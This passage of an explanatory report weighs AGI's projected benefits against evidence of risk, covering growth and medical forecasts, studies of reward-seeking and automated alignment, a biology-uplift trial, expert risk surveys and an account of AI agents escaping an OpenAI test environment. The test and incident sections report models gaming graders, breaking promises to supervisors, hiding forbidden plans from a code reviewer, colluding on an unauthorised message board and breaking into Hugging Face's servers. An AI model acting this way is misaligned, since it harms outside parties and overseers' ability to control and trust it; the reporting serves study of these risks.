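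He also expects more effective drugs to shorten clinical trials, since many trials are slow mainly because the drug barely works. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. COVID-19 vaccines, which were highly effective, went from first human trials to authorisation in about nine months. The argument is weaker for drugs meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease, since researchers may have to wait years to see who becomes ill, however good the drug is. Detecting rare or delayed side effects also takes many patients or long periods.

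Amodei is less confident about poverty. In his "dream scenario", developing countries grow by 20% a year, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. China's income per person is roughly five times sub-Saharan Africa's after adjusting for prices, so catching up at that rate would take about nine years even if the population did not grow. The scenario also depends on governments that take good advice, roads and power stations that can be built quickly, and little corruption. Invention alone is often not enough. Smallpox was still killing people in the 1970s, though a vaccine had existed since 1796.

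In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei still believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In 2024 he counted from the arrival of powerful AI, so the newer forecast leaves developers little time to build it first. His call for pacing suggests that he thinks most of these benefits could still be achieved after some delay.

### Economists' estimates of growth

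Economists disagree even more about growth. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add only about 1% in total to American GDP over ten years. He estimates that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by economic value, and that using it would be profitable for 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of the economy. If AI lowers the cost of these tasks by 14.4% on average, overall productivity rises by 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66%. Extra investment accounts for the rest of the gain in GDP. The 14.4% figure comes from trials of early AI tools, and the calculation leaves out new scientific discoveries. His estimate is therefore probably too low for the agents of 2026, but the bottlenecks that Demirer and colleagues found are a reason not to raise it in proportion to the new tools' abilities.

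Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise American productivity growth by almost 1.5 percentage points a year over the decade after businesses widely adopted it. That would leave productivity about 16% higher than it would otherwise have been. The estimate depends on most firms adopting the technology and most of the workers it displaces finding other productive jobs.

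Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), consider growth of around 30% a year, which would make an economy almost 14 times as large in a decade. Today, a firm that buys more machines without hiring more people gets less from each additional machine. If AI could do nearly all human work, a country could add workers by building more computers. Doubling both machines and AI workers would double output with existing methods, and more than double it if some of the AI workers discovered better methods. The country could then spend the extra output on still more computers. Erdil and Besiroglu consider such growth plausible but say that high confidence is unwarranted, because regulation or physical bottlenecks could prevent it. The low and high estimates differ largely because the low ones are for AI that helps with some tasks, while the high ones are for AI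 that replaces workers in almost all tasks.

### Whether tools would be enough

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that AI tools could bring most of the hoped-for gains in medicine, science and productivity without AGI, while people stay in charge. He defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks the danger is greatest when one system has all three. A tool such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is extremely capable at one job but does not pursue goals of its own. A general assistant can also remain a tool if people keep its autonomy low.

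He prefers tools because he doubts that anyone can control the alternative. Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* explains that developers can train a system to say the right things but have no method for making it reliably care about what people value. Even an obedient system could take over decisions gradually. A chief executive whose rivals use AGI to make faster and better decisions would feel pressure to do the same, and might eventually do little more than approve its advice.

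*Machines of Loving Grace* contains a reply, although Amodei wrote it before Aguirre's essay appeared. Amodei says people underestimate AI's effect on biology when they think of AI only as a way to analyse data. He imagines a virtual biologist that does everything a human one does, including inventing methods, designing experiments and directing the people or robots that carry them out. The weak-link argument supports him, since a tool that speeds up one stage leaves the others as slow as before.

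Suppose a new drug takes two years to design, three to test in the laboratory and five to test in patients. A tool that makes the design almost instant shortens the project from ten years to eight. A general system that also halves both kinds of testing shortens it to four. But if doctors have to follow patients for the full five years, the project takes six and a half years even with the general system. General systems are much faster only if most of the delay comes from work that better thinking can shorten.

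A general system also does not have to be highly autonomous. Scientists could use one at every stage of a project and approve each major step themselves. A few weeks of human review would add little time to a ten-year drug project. In software, where an agent can write a program in hours, review may take longer than the work itself, and requiring it would slow developers much more.

Whether AGI is necessary therefore depends on the benefit. Growth of 30% a year needs something close to AGI, because the forecast assumes that AI can replace nearly all human workers. Better schooling does not, since existing AI tutors teach well when students use them properly. Medicine is the hardest case to judge, because AlphaProteo and rentosertib show that specialised systems can already help to find new treatments, but nobody has yet measured how much sooner patients would get them if a general system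 ran the whole search.

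## Controlled tests and incidents involving the most capable models

Researchers cannot test AGI before it exists, but they can test the frontier models that may lead to it. These tests show whether a model is misaligned, whether its developers can correct it, and what dangerous work it makes easier. However, researchers often contrive the situations or switch off safeguards that customers' versions have. A bad result is therefore good evidence of what a model can do, but not of how often deployed models do it.

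### Learning to please the grader

Developers train frontier models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a programming task, the grader usually only runs a set of tests on the finished code. A model can pass these tests by writing good code, but it can also pass by finding the file that contains the tests and altering it. If altering the file earns a high score, training makes the model more likely to do it again. Getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend is called reward hacking.

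Training on thousands of different tasks may also teach a model a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what users want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as one that serves its users.

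Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, got round this problem by changing what a model believed. They made two copies of the model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred a certain style of code, A, and users who preferred another, B. The other copy's documents gave the grader and the users the opposite preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculated

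gap = (share of A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (share of A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A).

The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with users, and near zero if it ignores both. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might have recognised that as a test. To check the method, they used it on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

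The researchers then applied the method to four snapshots of o3, one of OpenAI's frontier models in 2025, from a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead, the results changed much less over the run, so the model was not simply becoming more responsive to everyone's preferences.

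Another experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. When the documents had taught the late snapshot that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, it broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents reversed the two preferences, it did so 9% of the time. The figures for an early snapshot were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A task that gave the model an incentive to falsify official reports produced a similar pattern.

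These results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the model in other ways. Customers never used these snapshots, so the 87% does not estimate how often ChatGPT breaks promises. But the experiment shows that a model's honesty can depend on whether it believes the grader wants honesty. That is a problem for developers who rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, especially since Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

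### Correcting known faults

Training can also remove bad behaviour, and AI may speed up that work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults in small open models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour and send it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions.

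The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that goes from 60% honest answers to 80% has achieved half of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests by taking the geometric mean of the shares of possible improvement achieved, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve just one of the tests. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests that the agents had not been trying to improve, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

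The agents also outperformed 28 experienced safety researchers, who proposed ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing results, while each of the agents' winning scores was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

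In a trial with models closer to the frontier, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only part of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The finding is encouraging because developers may need existing models to help align stronger ones, although two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which made the models.

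The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases, they resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In a few, they tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed their code. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts, but they warn that an agent that pursued reward more persistently might tamper with the scoring itself.

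The agents could make progress only because benchmarks for these faults already existed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves questions whose answers people cannot reliably judge. Even if the agents never sabotaged the work, their research could look convincing but contain errors that nobody noticed, leaving a developer wrongly confident that its next model was safe. Reward-seeking could cause such an error, because a model may score better for honesty by learning what honesty tests reward, without becoming more honest. Chen and colleagues made this explanation less likely by using unseen tests and open-ended conversations, but a model that recognised those as tests could still pass them. Their results are therefore more reassuring about the known faults of current models than about faults that may first appear in more capable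 ones.

### Help with dangerous biology

A model that does exactly what its user wants may still be dangerous if the user wants to make a biological weapon. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, though answering questions is different from working in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop such weapons.

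*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters off (77 people). For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus. Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

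With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the completion rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to more than two and a half times that rate. The AI group mostly did better on less demanding measures. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and when Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval for that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, also includes no effect. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

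*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on a computer instead of in a laboratory, and AI helped them much more. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. A lack of practical skill could explain why the laboratory trial found so little benefit, but it is probably not the only reason. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the trial participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate.

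The trial is a rare attempt to directly measure how much AI adds to the risk of a catastrophic harm. Any increase for novices using mid-2025 models was too small for the trial to establish. Current models without safeguards would probably help more, though only a new trial could show how much. The result is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who would be better at spotting bad advice and already have the practical skills novices lack.

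### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. The company used weaker safeguards than in its products because it wanted to learn what the models could do. While looking for ways to cheat, AI agents running on these models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

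An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, accounted for about 5%. Højmark and colleagues note that METR had tested Sol the previous month and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and some login credentials, and copied private test data into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) describes the immediate consequences as limited but points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital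 or power grid could have had much worse consequences.

Hugging Face discovered the attack first. It went to the police and announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The Record reported that its staff analysed the attack with an open model on their own servers after usage restrictions blocked their work. On 19 July, a security alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI connected this to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

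OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 4 July, agents' activity crashed an internal service. The leaders who dealt with the crash did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

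OpenAI begins its explanation with reward hacking. During a training run that contributed to the main model, increasingly complex forms of cheating became more common, and some earned rewards. The agents also persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated when they were supposed to work separately, and adopted one another's goals. During the incident, 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved.

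Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on a separate investigation and wrote a 91-page report, according to Platformer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the scoring program worked so they could trick it. They seldom seemed motivated to deceive people.

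Most agents had already obtained the answers they needed by cheating, and they wrongly expected the scoring program to check for that. According to OpenAI, the attack therefore did not raise their scores, although Booth had reported in July that it did. Some agents wrote that the activity was unethical and refused to take part.

METR and Redwood took no payment, but they relied on about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied, almost all from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with the company limited them to studying the agents' behaviour and excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the breach. Outsiders have therefore examined the agents' motives for attacking more closely than the damage they did. The account of those motives is also uncertain, because Højmark and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning often does not match what it finally does.

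Other escapes came to light in 2026. In April Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access during internal use. Booth reports that a researcher eating lunch in a park found out when an email arrived from the model. The day before OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, it revealed that it had shut down another internal model that had escaped its test environment. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. Nobody knows how many incidents remain secret, since OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose even the Hugging Face attack.

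### A security failure or a warning

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, sees the incident as a failure of ordinary security. She told Booth that such isolated test environments are notoriously insecure and that OpenAI's was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants, whose systems she used to audit, often physically disconnect critical equipment from the internet. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* adds that the break-in required no more hacking ability than people already knew such models had. OpenAI's later tests give this view some support, since the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions.

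Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, draws a more worrying conclusion, asking what developers should expect from much more powerful models if they cannot contain one this capable. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says today's capabilities make loss of control possible. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, suggests it might be the last such warning.

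These views are compatible. Weak security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and some recognised that they probably had no permission to do so. People who worry about AGI have long predicted that a system pursuing an unintended aim would work around human restrictions and acquire whatever access helped it. The agents did this for days. But their aim was narrow, and OpenAI stopped the test runs once it noticed. OpenAI had lost track of the agents but could still shut them down, so this was at most a brief and partial loss of control.

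The incident's known damage is tiny beside the recorded losses to AI-linked fraud, so it hardly changes a comparison of harm already done, but it matters more for expected harm. Because the main model was unreleased, most of the damage counts as harm from AGI development, though the gap between internal and public models can be short. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test, another internal model, from the same family as the now public GPT-6 Astra, also created an administrator credential for itself.

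The incident makes it considerably more credible that a misaligned system could escape its developer's restrictions, which is one part of the AGI scenario. It does not show how likely a catastrophe is, because the agents were trying to pass a test and had little reason to cause wider harm. The risk depends heavily on whether developers can improve containment faster than models learn to defeat it. An OpenAI employee told Booth that nobody can patch every route a creative AI might find. If so, developers will also need models that do not try to escape, but a reward-seeking model could pass their tests for this and still try to escape later.

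## What experts and forecasters estimate

Tests and incidents can show that a catastrophe is possible but not how probable it is, so researchers have to ask people for estimates. Most of their surveys cover only extinction or AI as a whole, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports 272 experts' ratings of 24 separate risks on one scale. Some of these risks come from products already in use and others mainly from more capable models, so the study comes close to comparing the two directly.

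### Twenty-four risks on one scale

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts came from 37 countries and needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to the field. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk was rated by 34 to 163 people.

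For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by September 2030. "Substantial" harm meant up to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" meant up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or a comparable harm that can't be measured in money, such as a global collapse of democracy. An expert who was sure of serious harm but unsure of its scale might put 50 points on substantial, 30 on severe and 20 on catastrophic. The published chance of catastrophe is the average number of points that experts put on the catastrophic level.

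The experts did this for two scenarios. In one, governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, no new safeguards (95% interval) | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
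| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers models that can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. A model that helped a terrorist make a virus would fit both, so the percentages cannot be added together.

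None of the 24 risks is called "AGI", and the study does not separate current models from future ones. Still, false information comes largely from products people already use, while dangerous capabilities and misalignment should matter more as models improve. If those two are treated as closer to AGI, the experts thought the risks closer to AGI were more likely to be catastrophic, but less than twice as likely. The intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap slightly, and not all the same experts rated both. Some risks already under way also scored highly. Even with pragmatic safeguards, the experts gave environmental harm a 12% chance of becoming catastrophic, and inequality and unemployment 11%.

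Dangerous capabilities and false information score almost the same on average severity, at 3.49 and 3.44 out of 5. But this average treats every step on the scale as equal, even though the minimum financial loss for severe harm is 100 times that for substantial harm, and the minimum for catastrophic harm is 1,000 times that for severe harm. The chance of catastrophe is therefore more useful for comparing the worst outcomes.

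The scenario without new safeguards resembles unregulated development, except that existing rules would remain. The experts estimated that pragmatic safeguards would more than halve the risk from competitive dynamics, the danger that developers in a race release unsafe systems. Saeri and colleagues left "pragmatic" vague, so each expert may have imagined different policies.

### Beliefs and thresholds

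Nobody can check a 21.5% chance of catastrophe the way they can check a weather forecaster's 20% chances of rain against hundreds of days, because the years from 2025 to 2030 happen only once. Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The experts disagreed most about how many points to put on the highest level. They answered at least eight months before the Hugging Face break-in, and some might rate misalignment differently now. One wrote at the time that AI tools were not yet advanced enough to create their own goals.

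The 21.5% figure is an average probability, not the share of experts who expect the outcome. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) misreports it in its headline as one in five scientists thinking AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The average could arise if every expert gave a figure near 20%, or if about a fifth were certain of catastrophe and the others ruled it out.

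The financial threshold also makes "catastrophic" less extreme than it sounds. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after pilot participants pointed out that some risks already did more than $10 billion in damage. The new threshold is still less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, and five years at that rate would pass the threshold, although AI featured in only about 4% of those losses. One expert argued that it would be hard to keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year with pragmatic safeguards. At that rate, the cost would reach $100 billion in five years without any single disaster.

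The threshold of a million deaths is much higher than the financial one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion in damage, so a million deaths would be equivalent to $2.2 trillion, 22 times the financial threshold. An expert could therefore, without contradiction, give dangerous capabilities a 20% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 and a tiny chance of causing extinction.

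### Estimates of extinction

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked 1,321 of them how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very large figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%.

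Other respondents answered slightly different questions. When the question set a limit of 100 years, the mean was 14.4%. When it asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, the mean rose to 19.4% and the median to 10%. These estimates are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

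The choice of respondents can affect estimates even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to nearly the same question from people attending an event at Harvard. Before the event began, their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are probably more worried than most to begin with. The gap may also partly reflect changes to the question, since the Harvard version added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and more than two years of AI progress between the two surveys.

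The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, where subject experts and superforecasters were encouraged to persuade one another. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to close the gap.

In a follow-up study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics examine one another's arguments for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. But when the participants considered a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the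 disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could become powerful enough to cause such harm, which makes forecasts of AGI's arrival especially important.

In May and June 2026 the Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), four frontier models search the web and answer similar questions every week. These were their median answers in September:

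| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The estimates depend on both the time horizon and the threshold for harm. The experts' figure for 2100 is about 17 times their figure for 2030. Their 0.3% for 2030 is about one-seventieth of the 21.5% that Saeri's experts gave to dangerous capabilities over nearly the same period, mostly because 800 million deaths is a far higher threshold than $100 billion. The panel also gave a 4.2% chance of a catastrophe that deadly from any cause by 2050, so it thought AI would account for about half of the risk.

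### What AI models estimate

There is some reason to take AI models' forecasts seriously. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting systems. The professionals did better by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily have been chance. But success on questions that resolve within months is weak evidence of skill at predicting events in 2100.

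Kauk put Grace's extinction question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Estimates were higher for more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Loss of control was given as the most likely cause in 88% of answers.

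The 241 opinions are not independent, because the models learned from much of the same text. That text probably included earlier surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned polls, experts, researchers or forecasters. Treating their answers as new evidence would largely mean counting the same human opinions twice. The higher figures from more capable models are more interesting, but Kauk found only a correlation with price, which could come from differences in how developers trained the models.

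### Shorter timelines to AGI

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The typical respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by some point between 2040 and 2050. Grace's respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would have fully automated every occupation by 2116. Some delay is plausible because firms take time to adopt new technology, but 69 years seems far too long. The wording of the questions probably affected these answers too.

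In early 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Since then, AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, according to VentureBeat, and OpenAI's president has said he believes his company has reached AGI. Developers have also changed their approach, relying more on reinforcement learning and on software that gives models tools and memory, so these developments do not quite refute the respondents. But the survey is no longer good evidence that AGI is far away.

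Researchers may also have become more willing to slow AI development. In the AAAI survey, more than 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control the resulting systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, and slowing is a milder demand than halting, so the size of any shift is unclear.

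Forecasts moved sharply that month because of a METR study of Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the main result. A combined score on many tests rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI itself accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. That implies that AI was multiplying the earlier pace of progress by

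1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

The figure surprised even people who expected rapid progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a level well beyond most definitions of AGI.

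They also tried several simpler methods. Extrapolating the recent rate of progress in a straight line put the superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027, and extrapolating how much developers say AI speeds up their work put it in mid-2028. These methods give fairly similar dates, but they are not independent, since most assume that recent trends at the leading companies will continue.

The group's earlier forecasts went back and forth. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. The group considered that the most likely single year, though their median dates were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland,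 Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their timelines had hardly changed. Less than three months later, the group concluded from the METR study that 2027 was likely after all.

Forecasters should update on new evidence, but this forecast now relies heavily on one study of one company. METR itself calls its 80% figure a guess. The public version of its report also omits the evidence for a key step in the argument, that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many sceptics remain unconvinced.

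If the new forecasts are right, AGI will arrive well within the five years that Saeri's experts considered. People often prioritize current models on the grounds that their harms are happening now while AGI is decades away, but that reason would no longer apply.

### Individual estimates

Well-known researchers' estimates of the probability of doom from AI range from nearly 0 to nearly 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, Yoshua Bengio at 20%, Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20% and Yann LeCun at less than 0.01%. The last three shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, so differences in basic technical knowledge can hardly explain the gap.

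Differences in definition explain part of the variation. The list's 46% for Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models with human feedback, is his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, *My views on "doom"*, he also gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 20% chance that most people would die within those ten years, and a list could fairly quote any of the three.

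Estimates can also become more extreme as people repeat them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei as giving a 10% to 25% chance that something would go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute later described the Axios estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction, which is a narrower and much worse outcome.

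*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates given in 2026 by several current and former researchers at leading laboratories. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Only Williams's figure is explicitly for unregulated development, and he does not seem to have given one for regulated development, so his estimate does not show how much he thinks regulation would help.

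Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that in September Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Mowshowitz reports that by November he thought AI might take over within six to twelve months. Forecasts this near are unusual because they can soon be checked. If no takeover happens, that will count against anyone who thought it nearly certain, but much less against someone who gave it a 10% chance.

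### Who answers, and how well they have done

People who worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers and to answer surveys about them. Of the 826 invitees whose responses Saeri and colleagues could track, only 20% completed the survey, and other participants nominated themselves. The experts rated the risks they had chosen to specialise in, which may have raised the estimates for both current and future risks. Selection is therefore a bigger problem for the size of the estimates than for their ranking, unless specialists in some risks are more alarmist than specialists in others.

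Good general forecasters are not obviously more reliable about AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. Google DeepMind's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Todd's later comparison also found that superforecasters had greatly underestimated AI progress. This is a reason to put somewhat less weight on their low extinction estimates, but someone who underestimates how fast AI will improve can still be right that people will keep control of it.

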